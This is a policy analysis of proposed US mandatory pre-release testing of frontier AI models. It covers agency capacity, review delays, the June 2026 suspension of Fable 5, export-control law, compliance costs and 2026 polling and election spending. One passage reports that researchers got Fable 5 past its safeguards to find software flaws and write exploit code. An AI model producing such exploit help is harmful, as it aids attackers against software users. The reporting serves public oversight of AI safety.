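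Even this would have missed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an evaluation. A model also changes throughout training, and no agency could examine every version. During training and evaluation, regulators could require secure test environments, constant monitoring and prompt accident reports, and send inspectors to check. The FRONTIER Act, with its incident reports and outside assessors, comes closer to this than the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, which ties its NSA review to release. A full test of the finished model would still help show what criminals could do with it.

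### CAISI's capacity and independence

CAISI, now CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised ten times the current budget, which suggests its sponsors thought CAISI was far from able to do the job.

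The agencies that the June order put in charge of testing are short of staff. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project, had gutted federal security teams. MeriTalk reports that in November senators proposed more than $60 million to fill critical posts at CISA, one of the testing agencies. Even if the money were approved now, training examiners would take time, so an immediate mandate could require tests that nobody was available to run.

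Since its 2025 renaming, CAISI's job has been to lead unclassified evaluations and work with the defence and intelligence agencies (Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). Even when it tests in a classified setting, it depends on other agencies for much of the secret information about what attackers can already do.

The intelligence agencies have been gaining influence over testing while the Commerce Department has been losing it. Hatheway noted that industry sources told the New York Times in May that the department's CAISI had been "sidelined". The June order then let the NSA's director decide which models it covered. Trump has since put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

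Intelligence officials know more about attackers but are also more secretive. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It collects intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in foreign systems, so it may want to keep quiet about flaws that an AI model finds. CAISI could lead the tests and call on the NSA for secret information, but only if the White House wanted a civilian agency in charge.

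CAISI's independence came into question again in November. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

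The report does not show that anyone has changed a finding. But Congress can supervise an informal arrangement less easily than an official one, and outsiders cannot check test results for interference if CAISI no longer publishes them. A mandate would make this more serious, because developers would have to accept the centre's judgement even if they suspected political motives. Congress could protect the director from dismissal without cause and require the centre to publish at least a summary of each evaluation. These protections would help even if testing remained voluntary.

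### Private evaluators

Private organisations already do a good deal of the testing. Irregular tested Astra on current commercial software and hardware without planting any flaws, which is more realistic than attacking a simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports substantial gains over Sol on easy, medium and hard tasks, though neither model solved any "elite" tasks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra and recorded its highest score yet on a virology test, 57.8 percent, according to OpenAI. Work of this quality suggests that government does not need to employ every capable tester.

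Private evaluators are more vulnerable to pressure from developers, who can limit their access or stop using them. Irregular's post thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing. The thanks may be deserved, but evaluators have a reason to be polite to a developer whose next model they hope to test. A law could remove much of this pressure by guaranteeing access and having officials assign the evaluators. It would not by itself give evaluators the classified information that Representative Josh Gottheimer considers essential, although the government could clear some of their staff to see it.

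Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies also hire outside evaluators. Officials could focus on tests that require secret information and leave most of the repeated testing during development to outside evaluators. They would also need to retest some models themselves, so that an evaluator who went easy on a client risked being caught. CAISSI could probably do that work sooner than it could examine every frontier model, but it would still need a larger staff and a director who stayed.

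## Whether mandatory testing would slow American developers or favour the largest

Opponents say mandatory testing would delay American models, help China catch up and protect the largest companies from competition. The United States has never had a federal testing law, so nobody can measure these effects directly. But the delay can be calculated from developers' release dates, and in 2026 the government held back several models without such a law.

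### How many days a review would add

The review periods under discussion range from 14 to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The June order allows up to 30 days. The Senate Democrats' bill for an AI Safety Board would have required 45, the Gottheimer–Lawler bill allows up to 60, and an early draft of the June order allowed 90.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The gaps were 45, 39 and 21 days. The table shows how many days late the models would have been if Anthropic had finished each one on its release date and then had to wait for government testers. It also shows how much an earlier start would help.

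| Review period | Each model, if testers can review several at once | Opus 5.5, if testers review one model at a time | Each model, if testers can review several at once and start 30 days before the planned launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 30 days | 30 | 39 | 0 |
| 45 days | 45 | 75 | 15 |
| 60 days | 60 | 135 | 30 |
| 90 days | 90 | 255 | 60 |

If the government had enough testers, every release would be delayed by the same number of days, so Anthropic would still release four models in 105 days. With a single team of testers, the delays would accumulate if each review took longer than the gap between models. Under a 60-day review, Opus 5.5 would have reached customers in February 2027.

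The number of testers can therefore matter more than the number of days the law allows for testing. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, an overloaded agency would miss its deadline, and developers would release some models unexamined.

Even with plenty of testers, a long review can also hold a model back until its replacement is ready. A 60-day wait would have moved Opus 5's release from 24 July to 22 September, the day Opus 5.5 was ready. With a 90-day wait, Fable 5 would have come out six days after Anthropic finished its replacement.

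Running the review alongside the developer's own testing removes most of the delay, because only the part of the review that runs past the planned launch date holds up the release. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. If the final version is ready only ten days before the planned date, a 30-day review of that version still adds 20 days.

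Exempting minor updates would also help. If Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had counted as minor, testers would have had two models to review in 105 days, and one team could have spent 45 days on each without a queue. Congress would need a better way to define "minor" than the version number, because developers choose their own version numbers.

Opponents are therefore right that mandatory testing would cause delay if a long review starts when the model is finished, but mostly wrong if a 30-day review starts a month before launch. Knowing how long before launch developers usually finish the final version, and how many days CAISI's 40-odd completed evaluations took, would settle much of the remaining dispute. The developers and the government already have this information.

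### The limit on access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic wanted to let about 70 more organisations use Mythos, bringing the total to about 120. The White House objected. Officials cited security, and some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the extra organisations without hampering the government's own use, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*.

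The legal basis is unclear. Press accounts say officials told Anthropic they disagreed with its plan, but do not describe a formal order. A testing law might not have covered the dispute, since the company was not planning a public release.

Nobody has published a figure for what the refusal cost. The likely losers were organisations that wanted to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Restricting access also did not keep out unauthorised users. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reported that they got into Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Kahn adds that the government did not examine OpenAI's plans to widen access to the similarly capable GPT-5.5 as closely.

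### The June suspension

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a report from Amazon. Its researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite safeguards meant to prevent this, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department issued its directive requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Anthropic switched both off.

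The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

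The department has both powers, but it stretched them. It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner.

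Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using Fable to receiving a program without its source code. Export rules let American companies give foreigners in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct the source code from it. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights or source code. It is hard to see why giving someone access to those answers should count as handing over the technology when giving them the machine-readable program does not. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein was more favourable, and told Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* that the government's position was "facially plausible".

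On 26 June the department let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the next day Anthropic restored Fable 5, which had been unavailable for about 19 days.

#### What it cost

Legion, a customer, reported the heaviest loss. The start-up, which had built its legal software around Fable 5 and employed engineers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It told the court that the shutdown had done immediate, irreparable and existential harm, according to 24 Канал's *На уряд США подали до суду через заборону Claude Fable 5*, a Ukrainian news report. This is the plaintiff's own account, but it shows how a suspension can hurt companies that did nothing wrong.

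Anthropic's loss is harder to estimate. In its share prospectus, the company warns that events like the suspension could happen again and damage its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its warning of "material revenue losses" concerns other events, including Trump's February order that federal agencies stop using its models.

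Anthropic's revenue puts a rough upper limit on its losses over the nineteen days. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day, which comes to $2.4 billion over nineteen days. The actual loss was probably a small fraction of this, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and older models such as Opus 4.8 remained available.

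Some disruption continued after the suspension because Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The benefit may have been slight. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check it.

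### Whether a fixed procedure would be more predictable

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which include Sol, went through a milder version of the same process. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, OpenAI gave them a limited launch to approved partners on 26 June and a public launch 13 days later, on 9 July. Between the two launches, CAISI ran additional tests and OpenAI's technical staff went to Washington to answer questions.

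These interventions compare well with the bills on length alone. A 13-day delay is shorter than any review period in the table, and a 19-day delay is shorter than all but one. A developer that cared only about the average delay might prefer ad hoc intervention to a fixed 30-day wait.

Planning for it is much harder. When OpenAI announced the limit on GPT-5.6, it could not give customers a date for the public launch. It sent the government lists of customers and received feedback, but the criteria for approval were unclear, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, after customers had begun to rely on the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to trace every internal tool that might call the suspended models and to find out which of their users were foreign nationals (Greenberg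 Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A business still waiting for a model under review would not have had to disconnect any tools.

Investors dislike this kind of uncertainty too. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models at will could hinder the company's share listing.

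A fixed review before release might not have prevented the June suspension, because officials acted on a weakness they learned of after launch. A testing law would make the government more predictable only if it also limited what officials could do after a release, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do for imminent catastrophes.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could take the more modest step of adding the technical features that concern it to the published export control list. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence, and Congress would not have to pass a testing law. But the list would not set a deadline for licence decisions, and without one, approval could delay a model for longer than either of June's interventions, even if the criteria were clear.

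### How far ahead of China American developers are

CAISI, UK AISI and David Sacks give estimates of the American lead that range from about four to nine months. The estimates measure different things, and hacking ability may spread faster than general ability.

A 30-day delay equals about a quarter of a four-month lead, or an eighth of an eight-month lead. A 90-day delay equals about three-quarters of the shorter lead, or three-eighths of the longer one. On the least favourable estimate, a 90-day delay could therefore use up most of the American lead.

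Even so, these fractions compare release dates. If a developer can keep training and using its models during a review, its research slows only when it needs the lost income or user feedback. Anthropic probably does not need the income urgently. According to thezvi, it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares.

Requiring a test before a developer's own staff could use a model would directly slow research. People who want earlier testing for safety should accept that it would set American developers back more in the race with China than testing before public release would.

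Delaying a model's release for testing also delays anyone who wants to copy it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. They cannot do this while only the developer and a government laboratory can use the model. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic claims, a delay to American releases would also delay Chinese developers, though by less.

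Losing foreign customers is a more immediate concern. *Investor and Informant*, a commentary by aicentral, reports that within a day of the June suspension, the Chinese developer Zhipu announced an open model and presented the ban as proof that international customers could not rely on American models. It also reports that Zhipu's shares closed up 33 percent the following Monday. The rise is weak evidence that customers switched, since a share price reflects investors' expectations that day, but it does suggest that withdrawing a model people already use gives competitors a better sales argument than delaying its launch by a few weeks.

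According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that tighter rules in Western countries could let rivals in less regulated places develop and grow faster. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in prospectuses, so the warning shows that the risk is plausible but not how large it is.

#### China's own tests

China already makes some AI testing compulsory. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Most of the risks concern what a model may say, starting with content that undermines the state or the socialist system.

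The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A developer can train a model, use it internally or offer it only to foreigners without being subject to the rules. They are therefore a poor comparison for American proposals on hacking and biological weapons.

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier for years under these rules, which is evidence against the claim that any compulsory test must cripple an industry. But their record doesn't show how close they would be without the rules. Staff shortages and slow procedures in the United States could also make a similar rule more burdensome there.

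To test the claim about China properly, researchers would need to compare American and Chinese models on the same tasks before and after a review rule took effect. Cloud companies' existing records of how many foreign customers changed suppliers in June would also help.

### Which companies the thresholds cover

Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft earn far more than any revenue threshold now proposed, so a law with such a threshold would cover them if their models were large enough. The proposals differ in how they treat companies with less revenue. The table applies four proposals to three invented companies.

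| Company | Hawley–Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework | Carson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising developer: trains above 10²⁶ operations; earns $300 million a year; spends $800 million a year on AI, including $300 million on computing for training | Covered | Annual audit, no assessor | Exempt | Covered |
| Research laboratory with no products: trains above 10²⁶ operations; spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, including $500 million on computing for training | Covered | Risk and incident reports only | Covered | Covered |
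| Efficient start-up: trains a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and $20 million of computing; earns almost nothing | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

At their current thresholds, all four proposals exempt small start-ups, so the claim that they would ruin ordinary small companies is wrong. A growing developer has the best reason to complain, because Hawley–Blumenthal and Carson would make it meet the same requirements as a company with 200 times its revenue.

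### What compliance would cost

Good figures for the cost of a government test are scarce, but we can estimate it roughly from Fable 5, whose testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards. If they spent 10,000 hours at $300 an hour, the labour would have cost $3 million. Secure computers and staff to answer the testers' questions would add to that.

UK AISI's annual budget is about $80 million, according to the Associated Press's comparison with CAISI. No bill would charge a single developer nearly that much, but the figure serves as an upper bound. It equals about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate and 16 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million. Such a charge would be trivial for the leading developers but could be serious for a company just above a threshold.

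Waiting for a review is likely to hurt new companies more than the paperwork does. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it still had several models to sell. A start-up with its first model under review would have salaries to pay and nothing to sell. A short deadline for reviews would help such a company more than a discount on testing fees.

The clearest favouritism in 2026 came from officials' decisions about who could use a model. Bove reported that more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 before the general public got Fable 5 back, while Legion and other small customers waited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A testing law that included staged release to "trusted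 partners" could preserve this advantage for large, well-connected firms, while a law that only required developers to give testers access would not.

Ad hoc intervention also gives companies an opportunity to complain about competitors. Amazon, whose report led to the suspension, sells competing AI models, and the order did not affect them. But Amazon had also invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, according to aicentral, so it stood to lose from the suspension. Nothing shows that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a procedure that required officials to verify a competitor's report before acting would make such complaints less tempting.

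To decide whether testing favours the largest firms, Congress would need to know what CAISI's evaluations cost developers of different sizes. It could require participants to report these costs for a year before it sets the thresholds.

### Openly released models

No threshold in the table exempts a model because its developer publishes the weights. Meta would face the same tests for an open model as for a closed one. A university or a small company would usually fall below the thresholds for computing power or revenue, and so be exempt whether or not it published the weights.

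Open models would face the same delay before release as closed models, but they would be more likely to fail a strict test than closed models with the same abilities. Anthropic answered the complaint about Fable 5 by adding a filter on its own servers, which no developer can do for downloaded copies. Testers would therefore have to judge an open model with its safeguards off.

Export controls produce the opposite bias. They generally exempt software that its maker has already published. This exemption is a plausible defence even for Fable 5, according to Harvard Law Review. The exemption would fit an open model better. Officials who rely on export controls can therefore suspend a closed model whose developer monitors its users, but may have no power over an equally capable model that anyone can download.

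An American testing law alone could not close that gap. It could perhaps stop American cloud companies from hosting a dangerous foreign model, but people could still download it abroad. A strict rule on open models would therefore hurt American developers more and prevent less harm as Chinese open models came closer to the frontier.

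## What voters want, and what the 2026 elections showed

Most Americans say they want outside testing of powerful AI models before release, even when pollsters warn them that it could slow developers down. But few voters seem to choose a candidate based on this issue, and the 2026 midterm elections revealed more about their attitudes to data centres than to testing.

### Polls by supporters of testing

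The Future of Life Institute, which wants mandatory reviews and a power to block dangerous models, released a poll of Republican voters on 22 May 2026, the day after Trump postponed signing his order. Kahn reported that 79 percent favoured government testing of models before release, and 87 percent favoured letting the government block any that threaten national security. His article doesn't give the sample size, interview dates or question wording, so readers can't judge from it whether the questions encouraged those answers.

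Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May for Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which published the poll's wording. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71 percent chose the statement "Independent security testing should be required by law for the most advanced AI systems." Another 17 percent wanted companies to test their own systems voluntarily, and 12 percent wanted no testing standards at all.

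ARI also asked whether the government should be able to delay a release if national security experts had found a serious cyber or biological threat, and 81 percent said yes. Respondents had to assume the experts were right, which makes delay easy to support. The political argument is mostly about cases where experts disagree, or where officials might have other motives. A similar assumption may explain why more Republicans in the Future of Life Institute's poll supported blocking than testing.

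Some of ARI's other questions also favoured its side. The survey began with questions about terrorists and hostile governments. A later question let voters choose between safety reviews like the Food and Drug Administration's (50 percent), government approval before release (41 percent) and "neither". Voters who preferred voluntary testing had no way to say so, so the combined 91 percent may overstate support for compulsory government review.

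The AI Policy Institute, a research group that generally favours regulation, asked the central question more directly. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June through online panels that people choose to join. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 65 percent wanted a law requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, and 22 percent preferred to leave review voluntary. Majorities of Democrats (70 percent) and Republicans (62 percent) chose the requirement. The question left out what would happen to a model that did badly.

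The Daily Signal's *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* reports a more lopsided result from a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, in which 82 percent wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4 percent did not. The Institute for Family Studies publicised what appears to be the same result in *By 20 to 1 Americans want the White House to safety test*. "Vet" could mean anything from a voluntary check to a licence, so opponents of a mandate could have said yes.

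### Polls by other organisations

Pollsters with less at stake have also found large majorities for caution, but they have usually asked broader questions than whether the government should test frontier models. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) gives figures from Gallup's polling with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competition. Researchers at the University of Maryland asked about audits of AI programs already in use. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked about reviews before deployment. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked about control over AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

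| Poll | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 (Public Citizen) | Safety tests of AI products by independent experts | 72% |
| University of Maryland, 2025 | Government audits of AI programs in use, with a duty to fix problems | 78% |
| Verasight, July 2026 | Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% |
| Verasight, July 2026 | Federal authority to block a risky system | 80% |
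| AP-NORC, October 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | Making it a high priority for government to keep AI under human control | About 80% |

Support for independent testing may not extend to government testing, since someone could want university scientists to examine a model and still object to handing it to the National Security Agency. Still, these surveys together make it unlikely that the advocacy groups found support only because of the questions they asked.

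General opinion of AI is also poor. In 2025, Pew found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while about 10 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026). In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 68 percent of respondents thought the government was doing too little about AI. Among Republicans, that share had risen from 53 percent in the spring to 58 percent.

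A poll on mandatory testing commissioned by the AI industry would be a useful check, but none appears to have been published.

### How wording changes the answers

In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Support was highest for mandatory guardrails when the only alternative was no regulation. It was lowest for government testing of models, in a question that warned testing could give officials too much influence and slow American development.

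The warning does not fully explain the difference. Support was still 65 percent on another question, which described a formal review process and included a warning about red tape, slower innovation and too much government control. The two questions differed in both the policy and the objection. To measure the effect of an objection properly, pollsters would have to ask two random groups the same question and mention the objection to only one.

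Voters don't seem frightened by the comparison with medicines that opponents use as a warning. When the institute asked them to choose between light-touch oversight and a formal safety review, mentioning drug approval as a model for the review, 68 percent chose the review.

Some poll questions combine policies that Congress could adopt separately. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports a January 2025 survey by the same institute in which 73 percent chose safety standards together with approval by a government board. Because respondents couldn't choose the standards without the board, the result is poor evidence of support for board approval.

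Voters' views on a ban also depend on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 63 percent of voters would temporarily ban AI more powerful than today's if the only other option were no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, support for the ban fell to 21 percent. Most of these voters would probably find the Sanders–Casar bill too strict and Daniel Lyons's plan to rely on companies and lawsuits too weak.

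#### China and cost

Pollsters usually don't find a majority for rapid AI development, even when they mention competition with China. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to AI and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China, according to Balara (2025). In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, slightly fewer than half of adults considered competing with China a high priority for AI policy. In 2024 America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that the threat of China leading in AI could weaken support for restrictions, but still only a minority favored rapid development.

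Voters care about foreign rivals, but many see them as a security problem. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose a goal for AI policy, 71 percent picked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent picked giving developers the freedom to innovate. David Sacks argues that American developers need to move quickly to keep that advantage. Many voters seem to share his aim without accepting that it rules out safety reviews.

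Voters also say they would accept trade-offs. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The AI Policy Institute found 70 percent support for cybersecurity requirements after warning respondents about costly compliance. But neither question specified a price or the length of a delay. People who accept slower development in principle might object to waiting three months for a product they use at work.

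#### Distrust of the government

Americans may want the government to test AI without trusting the current administration. In Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters in December 2025 how much they trusted the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protected the public. Thirty-nine percent answered "not at all" and 16 percent "not a lot", while 36 percent expressed a great deal or a fair amount of trust.

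Who holds office may affect support for testing too. When the AI Policy Institute asked about the government's existing tests, 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats were in favour. Democrats usually support regulation more than Republicans do, so distrust of Trump could plausibly explain the reversal. But the gap is only slightly larger than chance could produce in groups of about 350 people, and Republicans may care more about the national security risks the question mentioned.

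Despite their distrust of government, voters prefer it to the companies on AI safety. When the institute asked who should lead on safety standards, 62 percent chose the government and 24 percent chose the companies. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, though, 54 percent said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51 percent said the same of the federal government (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

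### How much voters care

In that Fox News poll, 77 percent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But people can call any number of problems urgent, so this doesn't show which one would change their vote.

Voters rank AI below several other concerns. A Marquette University poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but voters there ranked the cost of living, immigration and the economy higher, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report similar results from national exit polls, where the main concerns were the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

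Mandatory testing is a small part of AI policy, so even fewer people are likely to vote on it. A voter might sincerely support the requirement when a pollster describes it, then forget about it and choose a candidate based on petrol prices. In that case, legislators would have little to gain from making a testing law the centre of a campaign, though they would lose nothing by supporting one.

The issue may matter more later, since 74 percent of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue. But polls disagree about which age groups are more concerned, so campaigns have reason to be careful about targeting voters by age. The institute found that 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and over. AP-NORC, however, found more concern among people under 30 than among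 those 60 and over.

### What the AI groups raised and spent

Two networks of political groups spent heavily in 2026 to influence AI policy. Both used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light federal regulation instead of varied state rules. It has an arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that it also has a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Its rival, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Brad Carson co-founded Public First, and his other group commissioned the Morning Consult poll of Republicans.

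Public First Action, part of the second network, had raised $80 million before the election, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives both networks' spending and results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
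| Largest named donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Money raised or promised | $140 million | $80 million |
| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races then uncalled | 10 |

These totals are only roughly comparable. Public First supplied its own spending figure. Leading the Future said its network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.3 million raised directly. Some of the difference may have gone to its other arms, including the nonprofit.

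Both networks concentrated on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. An Intercept analysis of federal filings, reported by HR NEWS, found that by late October they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future believed early money did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

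Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 percent, compared with Public First's 59 percent, but it gave a lot of money to candidates in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, relaying a WIRED report, says most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost. Neither rate shows how many candidates won because of the money.

Campaign spending also did not guarantee that a candidate would support the donors' position on AI. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

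### Four races

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran and lost in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him.

Bores lost with nearly twice as much AI money on his side, so his defeat does not show that industry spending decides elections. It is also weak evidence of what voters think about government testing, because the RAISE Act does not require it. Leading the Future lost a planned $25 million donation over the campaign. Brockman withdrew it because OpenAI employees objected so strongly, though he had already given the group $25 million that year.

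Manny Rutinel did better with a similar record. He had helped write Colorado's AI law and made that work central to his campaign for the state's 8th congressional district (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). He won in November with Public First's help. His victory suggests that writing an AI law need not ruin a candidate, but Democrats were winning almost everywhere that day.

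Republican Senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, despite $4.8 million in support from two committees that back the AI industry. The money was not enough for her to win in a bad year for her party. Her loss doesn't show that voters rejected her because of the donors, and accounts of the race don't suggest that she and her opponent argued about government testing.

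Groups on both sides spent money on the race in Montana's 1st district. In the spring, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described the seat as reliably Republican and reported that Leading the Future would support Aaron Flint, whom Trump had endorsed. American Mission later spent more than $500,000 on Flint and Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of the industry, spent more than $1 million against Flint. Flint lost to a Democrat, and Buckhout also lost. The spending may have contributed to Flint's defeat, but so may the national swing to the Democrats.

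### The midterms and the exit polls

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The combined 56 percent has become the main evidence that voters want Congress to regulate AI.

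When voters call AI a major factor, their answer is weak evidence about testing, because it doesn't show whether they think government specialists should examine AI models before release. The answer could come from a farmer who fears that a data centre will use up the local water supply, a truck driver who expects a machine to take his job, or an electrician who wants more data centres because he hopes to build them.

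The question combined two subjects, and reports of it differ. Free Press Journal and Crowell & Moring say it covered both AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin describe it as a question about data centres. Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

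Another exit poll finding is better evidence of how voters feel about AI itself. Two-thirds told NBC that AI would harm society more than help it. That could make them more receptive to any new rule, but they might want protection for jobs or schools before tests for hacking risks.

### Data centres as a rival explanation

Unlike testing, data centres were directly on the ballot. By one count, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict them and approved all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Nationally, 76 percent of voters in the NBC poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

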